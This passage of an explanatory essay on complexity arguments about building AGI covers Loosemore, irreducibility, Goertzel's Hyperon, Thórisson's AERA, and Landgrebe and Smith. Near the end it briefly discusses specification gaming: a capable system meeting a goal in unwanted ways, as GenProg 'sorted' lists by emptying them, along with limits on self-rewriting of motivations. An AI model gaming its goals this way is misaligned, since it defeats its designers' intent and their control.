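The rules therefore determine everything the glider does, but they contain nothing about movement, and no cell ever moves. Someone who had only read the rules would have no particular reason to try these five cells, and would be even less likely to guess the arrangement called a glider gun, which produces a new glider every 30 steps. Zwirn writes that the only way to find out what that arrangement does is to run it.

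Loosemore went further and said that no function could take in the rules of Life and give back all its regular forms. He didn't prove this, and he cited only the opinion of "many people". Another member of the AGI list pointed out that a computer could find the patterns by running many simulations and searching through them. Loosemore replied that this didn't help with the reverse question, which was the one he cared about. He wanted to know whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted and then worked out the rules that would produce them.

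The planets' orbits are simple ellipses, and Newton was able to guess a simple law of gravity and prove that ellipses follow from it. Loosemore argued that Newton could make this guess because the connection between the law and the orbits was short. If the only way to get from the law to the orbits had been to simulate millions of kinds of particle, the orbits would have given Newton no basis for guessing the law.

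Conway found his rules by trial and error. Stanford University's *The Game of Life* quotes an account of how he and his students worked on squared paper and rejected many other rules before they reached a balance between life and death. But once people knew about gliders and guns, they began to use them as components, and Conway showed how to build a general-purpose computer in which streams of gliders carry the signals. People designed that computer deliberately, so even in Loosemore's own example, builders needed less blind trial once they had parts they could rely on.

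### Irreducible, undecidable and chaotic

A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation gives its outcome in fewer steps than running it. The term comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studied rows of black and white cells. In the simplest of these systems, each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the cells on either side, which allows 256 rules. Rule 254 turns a cell black if it or either neighbour is black. If only one cell is black at the start, there are 2*n* + 1 black cells after *n* steps, so anyone can work out the millionth step without running the earlier ones. Rule 30 is just as short, but its pattern looks random, and there seems to be no way to skip steps.

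The definition of a shortcut needs care, because a program could follow every step of rule 30 with the colours reversed, then swap them back at the end. It would never compute the original intermediate states, but it would save no time. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) therefore define irreducibility by how close a program's intermediate results must be to the real ones. Let *f*(*n*) be the state after *n* steps, and *T*(*n*) the least time in which any program can compute it. The process is irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) must first compute a close version of every earlier state. A version is "close" if a further calculation can turn it into the true state in time of the order of *T*(*n*)/*n*, which is about the average time per step. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no calculation of the *n*th state of an irreducible process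 can be faster than simulating the process.

This definition is clear, but it is hard to show that anything interesting meets it. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that nobody had rigorously proved that even rule 110, one of the best-known candidates, does. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) says that Wolfram doesn't seem to specify whether he means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows of one.

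A separate difficulty is that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. One such question is whether a pattern in Life will eventually die out. Running a pattern for 1,000 steps shows what it looks like at that point, but if it is still alive, it might die at the next step or never. Particular cases can still be easy, as the glider shows. The question is also undecidable only on an unlimited grid, because a finite grid has a finite number of arrangements and must eventually repeat one. Loosemore once cited a physics result about properties "decoupled from the fundamental interactions" as support for his view, but it has a similar limitation, and one of the physicists agreed that it was unclear what the result meant for finite systems.

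Chaos is different from irreducibility. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. One example is a process that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Any error in measuring the first number doubles at each step, so predictions soon become useless. But multiplying the first number by 2 to the power *n* and dropping the whole-number part gives the result of *n* steps at once, so the process is chaotic but not irreducible. In the Game of Life, people know the starting pattern exactly and every run comes out the same, so there is no measurement error, but they may still have to go through every step. When Yudkowsky referred to Loosemore's subject as "chaos theory", Loosemore protested that chaos had no relevance to AI.

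His own claim differs somewhat from each of these. A global-local disconnect concerns a system's regularities, such as gliders, while irreducibility concerns its exact state at each step. A system can have one without the other. Nobody could calculate the path of every molecule in a tyre, but physicists can derive the pressure from the molecules' average behaviour. So even if someone proved that a mind's detailed workings are irreducible, people might still be able to derive the things about it that matter to them, such as how well it reasons.

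### Mechanisms that mean nothing

If Loosemore is right, a mind might depend on parts that look pointless. In his 2008 reply to the blogger, he imagined a system whose units stand for objects and actions and learn in ways that seem sensible. It also has a few "funky" mechanisms, which maintain quantities that mean nothing at the level of thought. The system never reaches human intelligence without these mechanisms, but nobody could have deduced that it needs them or explained afterwards why they work.

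Loosemore gave a longer illustration on the AGI list. Suppose evolution made minds out of units that each stand for a concept and constantly fight one another. Someone who looked inside would mostly see orderly behaviour, such as two concepts combining to form a third, and might build a tidier version without the fighting. That version would fail, because the fighting kept the system in balance, rather like competition among species. Loosemore thought that 99 per cent of such a mind might be perfectly understandable, but that the designer would still fail, because knowing what the remaining 1 per cent does for the system would not reveal what it looks like.

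Loosemore gave a more concrete example in an exchange with Goertzel and James Ratcliff, another member of the list. Goertzel had suggested that an AGI could manage its own complexity by tuning its own settings, with slightly simpler components adjusting more complex ones. Loosemore asked him to imagine that designs which attach a number to each statement, such as a truth value of 0.9 for "I like cats", stop working as they grow, and that the only designs that work store no truth values. Those designs would instead produce a truth value by applying some operation to a whole cluster of symbols. Tuning could not turn the first design into the second, because the mistake is in the architecture. Goertzel's other reply is harder to answer. Loosemore had complained that his critics offered only intuitions, and Goertzel pointed out that Loosemore's argument depended on intuitions too.

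Loosemore's remedy was a systematic search, which he called "theoretical psychology". He wanted software that would let someone who wasn't a hacker set up 100 different cognitive systems, feed them the same data, compare what happened inside them, and start on another 100 the next week. He also advised staying as close as possible to human psychology, since evolution had already done most of the searching.

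Wilson doubted that anyone could think up a hundred designs in a week unless they were very simple or very similar. He also denied that the method was new, because researchers usually fall back on trial and error when a design disappoints them. Douglas Lenat, for instance, had tried hundreds of hand-written rules in Eurisko, a program that also modified itself. Wilson's first objection is more serious, because if the crucial mechanisms bear no visible relation to what they do, even thousands of designs would cover very few of the possibilities. Loosemore therefore needs human psychology to narrow the search a great deal.

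### Is the mystery in the mind or in the observer?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows it. Chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists have a detailed theory of how. He objects to using "emergence" as an explanation by itself. Learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let anyone make new predictions about minds.

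This is a fair complaint about many people who have used the word, but it mostly doesn't apply to Loosemore. He was warning that a certain way of looking for an explanation of intelligence would fail, not trying to explain intelligence by calling it emergent.

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) is more damaging. He argues that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about a person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. People who don't understand intelligence come to feel that it is impenetrable by nature, and they mistake this feeling for knowledge.

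Loosemore could answer that some barriers to prediction are in the system itself. If a process is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, even the cleverest observer has no shortcut for predicting it. Zwirn makes this point against people who think emergence depends only on the observer. But nobody has shown that minds are irreducible in this sense. Part of Loosemore's evidence was that no one had yet found an analytic account of the mind, which is what Yudkowsky would expect if people simply hadn't worked it out yet.

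Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares return to the subject in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They acknowledge that the field has progressed by growing AIs without understanding them, but they still think people can understand intelligence in principle. They note that the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry, and that he was wrong. They also point out that people learned what fire is and how to control it, even though nobody can predict which ember will fly off a burning log first. Finally, they argue that one messy mind doesn't show that every mind has to be messy.

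That last point weakens the inference from "evolution's design is tangled" to "every design is tangled", but it doesn't show that a clean design exists or that people would find one soon. One commenter on the 2008 essay suggested that some systems are just a mass of details and can be mastered only by mastering those details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time. Loosemore's advice about method could still hold if such insights exist but people are unlikely to find them in a reasonable time.

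Yudkowsky also objected on safety grounds. He conceded that copying the brain neuron by neuron would eventually work, as would simulating evolution on a big enough computer, but he wrote that anyone who built an AI without understanding it would have no grounds for predicting a good result. He had already told Loosemore in 2005 that he had given up "blind exploration" because he wanted a friendly AI, not just any AI. Both men therefore agreed that a builder who works by trial and error has no guarantee of a good result. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to get the theory first, while Loosemore thought the theory would never come and that builders would have to make do with weaker evidence.

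The blogger who discussed Loosemore's paper raised a different objection, which is that logical systems can be irreducible too, so irreducibility is no reason to abandon them. A program that plans by searching through possible actions is thoroughly logical, but nobody would need it if its designer could work out the best plan directly from the rules. The blogger did concede that hard problems force a program to approximate, and that good approximations seldom follow from a description of the problem, so AGI research might have to rely on experiment instead.

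Loosemore answered that his argument was about low-level mechanisms, which in every serious proposal for a mind tend towards the features that make other systems impossible to analyse. He said he had never argued from the difficulty of tasks such as planning, since people could reply that planning programs get better every year.

A commenter on the same blog thought the problem was not new. Computer scientists have known since Turing that nobody can predict in general what a program will do, and programmers can rarely prove that a large piece of software is correct. They write software that works anyway, and the commenter saw no reason why AI should be different. Loosemore's reply to the blogger suggests that ordinary programmers manage this by keeping the interactions between parts simple enough to follow, which he believed would be impossible with a mind. But as with Langton's version of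 the argument, the lack of a general method doesn't show that engineers will fail. To show that, Loosemore needs a strong form of his second premise, in which the tangled interactions can't be confined to a few well-tested components.

### Would anyone notice if Loosemore was right?

Loosemore ended his 2008 reply by predicting that researchers who ignored the problem would never come across clear evidence of it. They would start new approaches, make progress in specific areas, fail to join the pieces together, and conclude that AI was harder than they had thought. He said this was exactly what had happened over the previous fifty years.

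Loosemore's theory predicts its own lack of clear evidence, which ought to make people suspicious. Fifty years of disappointment are weak support for it, because they fit several other explanations equally well, such as slow computers, too little data, or a hard problem that people would eventually solve.

The argument can still be tested. He challenged the Bayesians to build a system that formed new abstract concepts far from its original programming and had no tangled mechanisms. If someone designed a general intelligence that way, from parts whose purpose they understood, he would be wrong. He admitted in 2006 that minds might turn out not to be complex, and said that this would be "extraordinarily interesting". Researchers could also run smaller tests. They could remove whatever they can't interpret from a working system and see whether its abilities collapse, or make small changes to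 its mechanisms and see whether they can predict the effects on the whole.

On the AGI list, Loosemore said he was talking about risks, not certainties. He argued that researchers should assume the worst because nobody could work out how likely the problem was, and ignoring it could waste decades. But if a clean design is possible, years of searching among strange mechanisms would delay it, and the builders might end up with a mind they understood less well than they could have.

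### What experiments can still show

People can sometimes predict what a system will do even when they can't derive it from the system's rules. Langton's ant, a program named after the founder of artificial life, is an example. The ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line for ever. Zwirn reported in 2023 that mathematicians could not explain this from the rules and knew it only by observation. Anyone who has watched it happen can still predict that the ant will do the same next time.

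Loosemore's own method depends on predicting a mind's later behaviour from its behaviour in experiments. Otherwise there would be no point in building 100 designs and comparing them. He therefore can't hold that minds are unpredictable in every sense, and his argument doesn't support the strong version of claim C, that operators couldn't keep a mind within any limits they chose.

People can also sometimes derive a limit on a system when they can't derive its behaviour. In Life, each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no pattern can spread by more than one square per step, even if nobody can work out its fate. Wilson wanted a similar limit for AI. He accepted many kinds of unpredictable behaviour, as long as the system's goals provably stayed within certain bounds. The speed limit in Life follows directly from the rules, whereas nobody has a comparably simple rule that separates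 safe goals from dangerous ones. But Loosemore's argument doesn't rule out such a bound, because it concerns deriving the whole of a mind's behaviour, and a bound requires much less.

Experiments also have limits. Someone who has watched a thousand gliders cross an empty grid in Conway's Game of Life can be confident about the next one, but hasn't learned what happens when a glider hits something. The glider may vanish or set off a burst of new patterns, depending on exactly how it hits.

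## How did AGI researchers build systems meant to organise themselves?

Loosemore wanted researchers to build hundreds of cognitive systems and compare them. Goertzel and Thórisson each spent decades on one line of designs instead. Both expected most of a mind's structure to form by itself, but they still had to decide what to build first to make that possible.

### The mind as a network of patterns

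Goertzel started from the "psynet" model, a theory he developed over four books in the 1990s. *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) describes a mind as a population of small processes, called "magicians", that recognise patterns and create new ones. When magicians act on one another, they can produce new magicians, and some can destroy others.

Goertzel admits that this sounds like chaos, but he thinks order comes from groups of magicians that keep re-creating their own members. Suppose that A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B. Each one soon disappears, but the other two replace it, so the group survives. This is autopoiesis, or self-production. Goertzel thinks that thoughts, feelings and beliefs are all such groups. A belief can therefore last because it helps the organism reach its goals, or just because its parts keep re-creating one another.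 He suspects that many irrational belief systems survive mainly for the second reason.

For a mind to work, these groups must also settle into a larger structure that Goertzel calls the "dual network". It is partly a hierarchy, as in vision, where lines combine into shapes and shapes into scenes. It is also a web of associations, like human memory. The same processes make up both, so when an item moves to a part of memory where it fits better, the hierarchy changes too. Goertzel considers this a form of natural selection. The network becomes unstable if it changes too freely and stops responding to anything new if it changes too little.

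Goertzel claims that a psynet is both necessary and sufficient for a mind, but he says this depends on the "crucial assumption" that the dual network would keep re-creating itself once its magicians were running. The model also gave programmers little guidance. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the books contained rough sketches of AI designs, but that nobody could have implemented them without making many other difficult decisions. Hillis had made much the same complaint about emergence in general.

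### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel and colleagues quote a 2023 talk in which Goertzel described how he made those decisions. As a young man he disliked the rule-based programs that dominated AI, because it seemed absurd to write down everything a person knows. Once he began programming, he understood why other researchers used them, because "achieving anything with self-organizing systems was immensely challenging". In the early 1990s he spent a lot of time on programs that recognised patterns by self-organisation. They were intriguing, but he found no practical use for them. He wondered whether they were just too small, given the number of neurons in a brain, or whether the approach was fundamentally flawed.

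In the late 1990s, Goertzel tried to build a larger self-organising system. His Webmind project aimed to run many pattern-recognising agents over the internet. It was already a hybrid, combining self-organising agents with logical reasoning and programs that evolved. Goertzel says the technology of the time was inadequate for such a system, so Webmind didn't settle his question about the effect of size.

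Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, used similar methods but was more structured. Webmind's software went through the agents in turn, and thinking was whatever the agents did collectively. Novamente's software went through a list of cognitive processes, such as reasoning, which all worked on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel thinks Novamente's arrangement runs more efficiently on ordinary computers, which keep memory separate from the processor, and that Webmind's would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors.

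Goertzel adopted more structure largely for practical reasons, and he kept the psynet view of what a mind is. He also came to see advantages in combining methods. Neural networks handle sight and hearing well, but Goertzel and colleagues argue that working memory needs symbols, because a mind has to vary and recombine the items in it. His experience is good evidence that it is hard to get results from purely self-organising programs, but it doesn't show why, because he never got to run one at the size he thought it might need.

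In 2008 the team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog, so that outside programmers could work on it. OpenCog was hard to use and to scale up. When two developers connected it to a library for neural networks, it was far slower than the networks. The team eventually decided to rebuild it almost from scratch and named the new version Hyperon.

### How several methods might help one another

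Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon all keep their knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. A link in the Atomspace can join any number of points, rather than the usual two, and can also point to another link. The network can therefore represent "Ann doubts that cats like water" by linking Ann to the link between cats and water. Hyperon adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are pieces of the Atomspace. A program can search the network for a pattern and rewrite what it finds, including other programs.

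CogPrime, from 2012, is the team's main plan for a mind that runs on this software. Its attention allocation method scores each item for short-term and long-term importance. Importance spreads along the links, so an item can become important because related items are. Items whose short-term score is above a threshold make up working memory. Another method uses probabilistic logic to draw uncertain conclusions from observations. An evolutionary method varies pieces of the network and keeps the variations that best meet some criterion. Other methods look for recurring patterns or blend old concepts into new ones.

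Each method is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others, which Goertzel calls "cognitive synergy". For example, a robot might have to get a ball out from under a sofa. Its logic could follow a huge number of chains of reasoning, most of them useless, but the importance scores allow it to ignore those about unimportant things. If the logic still gets stuck, the system can translate the unfinished problem into a form that the evolutionary method can use, and that method can look for new patterns among the concepts involved. A new concept such as "long thin object" might then make the chain of reasoning much shorter. The evolutionary method takes a long time to test every candidate, but logic can use past experience to narrow the search, and a simulation can test candidates quickly.

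Goertzel and colleagues expect larger structures to emerge when all these methods run at once on one big network. One of these would be a model of the system itself, which no programmer would write directly. But they only suspect that the particular interactions they describe are critical, so synergy is still a hypothesis. The methods could also interfere with one another, and Loosemore would say that nobody can tell which will happen by studying them separately. Researchers could find out by comparing the system's results with and without each connection.

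In the early versions of Hyperon, people design the Atomspace, the core algorithms and the top-level goals, and write the first programs. The system is supposed to learn further programs, choose its own subgoals and build up its knowledge. Some of this activity serves a goal, but the rest, such as the spread of importance and much of the forming of concepts, does not. Goertzel and colleagues expect later versions that surpass human level to redesign their core algorithms as well. They also intend Hyperon to be an open-ended intelligence, whose goals can change as it develops.

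### What Goertzel's systems have done

Goertzel and colleagues believe that Hyperon's design is broad and complex enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that radically superhuman intelligence would almost inevitably follow. The results so far are much more modest. Novamente produced research papers and a few practical uses, mostly in language and signal processing. A few applications used OpenCog, but Goertzel says the project "pretty much failed" to attract the large community of programmers he had hoped for. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that Hyperon systems lacked many aspects of general intelligence that ordinary one-year-olds have.

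On 13 November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released the "Alpha 1" version of Hyperon. In the announcement, Goertzel said that the Atomspace and MeTTa had become extremely fast and scalable, but that work remained. According to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), by early December he had also published a white paper that combines Hyperon with PRIMUS, a design in which "cognitive loops" guide goals and pattern discovery.

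At the start of 2026, Hyperon was an early set of tools for people who want to build AGI. Faster tools may matter a great deal, since Goertzel blamed slow or inadequate technology for several of his earlier disappointments. But the case for CogPrime depends on its methods producing more together than they do separately, and speed alone doesn't show that they do.

### Why Thórisson gave up building minds by hand

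Thórisson came to self-organisation after nearly two decades of building AI systems in the usual way. He had worked on software that let Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children, and on an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interrupting people. Such systems had dozens of hand-written modules that exchanged messages, and he and his collaborators had developed a method for assembling them. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, Thórisson (2009) argued that this kind of work would never lead to general intelligence. He called it "constructionist" because the programmer builds the system piece by piece, like a construction worker putting up a building.

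His main reason is that some functions, which he calls "transversal", involve the whole mind. They include attention, learning and drawing analogies. Attention, for example, has to affect what a robot looks at, remembers, plans and tries to learn. But programmers write each module to accept particular kinds of data, and some modules, such as commercial speech recognisers, can't be inspected or changed. An added attention module could adjust the others only in ways that their programmers had provided for. For the same reason, a learning module couldn't reorganise the whole system, so the system couldn't grow as a child's mind does.

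Thórisson also found that larger systems had many more unanticipated problems. Modules that interacted only occasionally, and in complicated ways, were especially hard to understand, and he says these problems grew exponentially with the size of the system. His own construction method improved on standard ones by a constant factor or so at best, and he thought a mind would have to be vastly larger than anything he had built.

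This argument for claim A differs from Loosemore's. Loosemore thought that nobody could work out which mechanisms a mind needs. Thórisson thinks a mind has too many connected parts for people to write and join by hand, which could be true even if they understood every mechanism. He presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that readers may object that he draws general conclusions from two of his own systems. His experience is strong evidence that his former method had limits, but weaker evidence about every method that relies on human designers. He later classed neural networks as constructionist too, even though training gives them a lot of structure that nobody writes.

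In Thórisson's alternative, "constructivist AI", people write a small seed of code and the system builds most of the rest from experience. The name refers to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own understanding. Thórisson thinks the components must be small and simple, because a system that rewrites itself has to analyse its own parts, and bigger parts take more intelligence to understand. Such a system has hundreds of thousands of components, each no larger than a short function. He knew of one system built this way, Loki, which performed in a play in Paris in 2005. Loki showed that existing computers could run such systems, but Thórisson said it also showed how much people still had to learn about building, debugging and analysing them.

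Vernon and colleagues had written that people can't directly interpret the representations inside an emergent system. Thórisson wants a system that organises itself but is still readable, because it must be able to read its own code.

### How AERA works

Thórisson designed his system, AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), with Eric Nivel and researchers at several institutions. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) explains the name. "Autocatalytic" means AERA's components produce other components, much as Goertzel's magicians do. "Endogenous" means its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals, so people can give it instructions but can't steer it directly. "Reflective" means it can analyse and rewrite its own structure.

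AERA's knowledge consists of facts and models. A fact records an observation, its likelihood from 0 to 1, and the period for which it holds, in microseconds. A model is a small program that connects one state of affairs with another. For example, a model might connect giving the command "grab" when the robot's hand is at a cube with the cube becoming attached to the hand. If AERA runs this model forwards, it predicts that the cube will be attached after the command. If attaching the cube is a goal, AERA runs the model backwards to get the subgoals of moving the hand to the cube and giving the command.

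AERA then compares each prediction with what happens. It raises its confidence in a model after a correct prediction, lowers it after a wrong one, and discards models that keep performing badly. It creates new models when it detects something new.

Thórisson handles transversal functions such as learning, planning and attention without giving each its own module in AERA. All three come from running the same models. Better models lead to better plans, which direct attention to events that matter for the system's goals, so AERA is more likely to learn something useful next. To allocate attention, AERA estimates the value of each reasoning job and does the most valuable ones first. When it is short of time it drops the rest, and when it has time to spare it considers less urgent goals.

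Thórisson complained that computer scientists usually reason about a computation without considering how long it takes, although a robot has to answer a question before the person asking gives up. AERA attaches times to everything it represents, and it models its own operation as well as the world so that it can plan how long to think.

### Learning to conduct an interview

Thórisson's group tested AERA in a project called HUMANOBS. The European Union gave the project a €2 million grant in 2009, according to IIIM, an Icelandic research institute that Thórisson founded. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments in which an AERA program called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview. Motion sensors tracked the people's heads and arms, microphones recorded their speech, and each person saw the other as an animated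 figure behind a desk with objects on it. S1 had to learn to act as both interviewer and interviewee, as the people did.

In the first experiment, the interviewer used a fixed set of sentence fragments to ask the interviewee to pick up and move coloured cubes and spheres, and the interviewee did so without speaking. In the second, the interviewer asked whether objects such as cans and glass bottles could be recycled, and the interviewee answered. They spoke in many kinds of sentence, with a vocabulary of about 100 words. They also pointed at things and used words like "it" for objects they had already mentioned.

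S1 watched until it could accurately predict all the major types of event in the conversation. This took about two and a half minutes in the first experiment and about 20 hours in the second. It then played each role opposite one of the people it had watched, for about 10 minutes in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Nivel and colleagues report that S1 had learned word order, what the words meant and how to use them in conversation, along with when to point and what "it" referred to.

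Nobody gave S1 a grammar, but it didn't start from nothing. In the first experiment, its seed contained:

- commands to move its hand, grab, release and point;
- models of what those commands do, such as how "grab" attaches an object to the hand;
- categories for its inputs, including an object's type and colour, the speaker's role, and speech.

The researchers also gave S1 goals suited to an interview. One was to please the interviewer, which they defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. Another was to get the interviewee to speak. According to their paper, the two participants' goals gave S1 high-level information about the interview format. The claim in IIIM's summary that S1 had no information at all about how people conduct interviews is therefore an exaggeration.

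Even so, 20 hours is a short time to learn so much about a conversation without being given a grammar, and the result supports the idea that a small seed can grow into something much more complicated. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence. The 2013 report by Nivel and colleagues describes several levels of learning system. A system at the first level above the machine learning of the day can learn one complex task in one situation. Higher levels require several tasks, then new situations, then a wide range of environments. The group was aiming for the upper levels, but both experiments were interviews across a desk, so they show roughly the first.

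The project is now called OpenAERA. Its *Methodology* lists requirements for intelligence, such as learning cumulatively, knowing about causes and working independently of any one subject, and states that AERA meets all of them. It explains how AERA's design addresses some of these requirements but gives no test results. AERA's most substantial demonstration still seems to be the interview from more than a decade ago. Thórisson said it was "completely unclear" whether AERA could reach human-level intelligence.

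### Can people predict how a seed will grow?

Thórisson expects a system that writes most of its own code to remain under its designers' control. In an interview with MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, he said that self-organising principles should let an AI grow "in a reasonably predictable way" from its seed, according to the top-level goals, or drives, that its designers put in the seed (Muehlhauser, in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*).

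According to the 2013 report, AERA's designers would limit the system by giving it constraints as well as goals, and by preventing it from rewriting certain parts of itself, especially the part that manages its motivations. If it could rewrite that part, it might remove the constraints.

Thórisson also thinks ordinary software is less predictable than people assume. Programmers make mistakes that show up only in particular circumstances, and they can't test a complex program in every circumstance it will meet. A program without a model of itself can't detect and correct its own failures. He compares a self-modelling system to a grandmother, whose family can be fairly sure she won't rob a bank because they know her history and what people are like. AERA should be easier to predict than a person, because people can also read its internal models.

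Nivel and colleagues say that AERA is suitable only for missions that don't need strict determinism, because it may handle a situation differently after learning something new.

This plan's weak point is the choice of limits and goals. Getting the interviewer to say "thank you" was a good enough goal for a short conversation about recycling, but a much more capable system might achieve it in ways its designers would hate, much as GenProg "sorted" lists by emptying them. Preventing the system from rewriting its goals would not prevent this.

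Muehlhauser raised a similar point after Thórisson said that people who fear superhuman AI are imagining something with all the faults of present-day software. Muehlhauser replied that they were probably worried about arguments like those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which don't depend on the software being faulty, and asked whether Thórisson thought he had answered those too. Thórisson said "Yes, absolutely", but didn't explain how. Earlier in the interview he had been more cautious, describing AERA as "seemingly predictable" and saying that his group was still in the middle of the research.

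## Does complexity make artificial general intelligence impossible?

Goertzel and Thórisson disagreed about how to grow a mind, but neither doubted that people could do it. Landgrebe and Smith also regard minds as complex systems, but they conclude that nobody will ever build one (claim B). In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they write that they mean "not ever", and that people can't engineer even a crow's general cognitive ability.

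### The argument

Slightly condensed, it goes:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. The only way to engineer a match for it is to emulate that system in software, and this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains obey the laws of physics, so they don't rely on strong emergence. But they think people can't use those laws to predict what a brain will do. That would take a model that is "synoptic and adequate", which the philosopher Jonathan Simon, in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023), explains as able to make predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. Landgrebe and Smith say the obstacle is mathematical, so faster computers and more data would not remove it.

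Simon summarises the seven properties of complex systems that they say defeat modelling:

- **Evolutionary character:** the system's boundaries, parts and kinds of interaction change over time.
- **Element-dependent interactions:** different parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and the roles can change.
- **Force overlay:** all four fundamental forces of physics are typically at work together.
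- **Non-ergodicity:** averages don't reveal the path the system will take.
- **Drivenness:** a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down.
- **Context-dependence:** the line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- **Chaos:** small differences at the start can become large ones later.

A coin game illustrates non-ergodicity. Each player starts with £100. Heads adds 50 per cent to a player's money, and tails takes away 40 per cent. Half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05, so the expected average grows by 5 per cent a round and passes £13,000 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so someone who gets 50 of each ends up with about 52p. A few enormous winners account for the average, which makes it a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

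A driven system is one that keeps receiving energy from outside. A pan of water on a lit stove doesn't settle, because the flame keeps heating it. A cup of tea, by contrast, cools to room temperature whatever happens in it on the way, so anyone can predict how it will end up. Animals are also driven, as long as they keep getting energy from food.

A system can also change from predictable to complex. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) classifies the Chernobyl power station as non-complex in its normal state but complex from the power surge of 26 April 1986 onwards.

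These properties make prediction harder, but some of them don't, on their own, make a system impossible to model mathematically. The coin game is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic give both the average result and the typical player's result. The number-doubling process discussed earlier is chaotic, yet it has a formula for every step. Landgrebe and Smith have said that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex. If so, some complex systems are easy to model. If they mean that only all seven together make modelling impossible, they have to show that intelligence depends on all seven. Simon points out that researchers still dispute how chaotic a healthy brain is.

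### Is there a proof?

In the most thorough reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model the brain with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that this problem has no solution by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that someone has modelled a brain.

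In further support, Landgrebe and Smith say that a solution would take discoveries "even more far-reaching" than calculus, that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come, and that nobody has proposed a way round the obstacles. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as ones that nobody can predictively model. That definition makes the third step trivially true, but it also means that nobody knows whether the brain is a complex system until they know whether anyone can model it.

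There is evidence that brains are hard to model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) mentions the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped every connection between them but still can't model the worm's behaviour. Simon counters with NASA's recent missions to asteroids. Nobody can exactly solve the equations for three or more bodies under gravity, but NASA's engineers approximated the solutions well enough to reach the asteroids. However, Smith lists the solar system among the non-complex systems, so this example shows only that people can often do without an exact solution.

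Some critics of this school argue that brains are physical and computers can compute whatever physical systems do, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith answer that this establishes nothing. They are partly right. The universal approximation theorem, which critics cite, guarantees that some large enough neural network will come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function over a limited range, but it doesn't provide a way to find that network. Still, the lack of a method doesn't rule out a solution. Nobody has settled whether people could ever model a brain well enough to emulate it.

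### Must a machine model the brain to match it?

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that building AGI requires a model of the brain. If that assumption is false, AGI may be possible even if nobody can ever model a brain.

Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator, for example, adds faster and more reliably than any person, though its designers didn't model the neurons people use for arithmetic. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers need only simulate human thinking. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assume that AI requires emulation, and he compares their argument to concluding that no one can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

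Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept some cases of this kind. They call the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a "stunning achievement", and DeepMind's engineers built it without modeling a Go player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this success to Go's fixed rules and confined settings. But a general intelligence has to cope with weather, markets and other people, which are also complex systems, so they think a machine would need adequate models of them.

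Simon doubts that people have such models either. Forecasters' computer models of hurricanes are far from perfect, but they are arguably the best tools anyone has for coping with hurricanes. If rough models are enough for coping, a machine can cope by using them. If they aren't enough, people don't cope either, so a machine can match people without coping.

He also distinguishes two meanings of "emulation." One is to copy a particular hurricane exactly enough to predict where it will reach land. The other, which meteorologists can already do, is to produce something that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Uploading one's own mind to a computer may require an exact copy, but an AGI needs only human-level intelligence and doesn't have to resemble any actual person.

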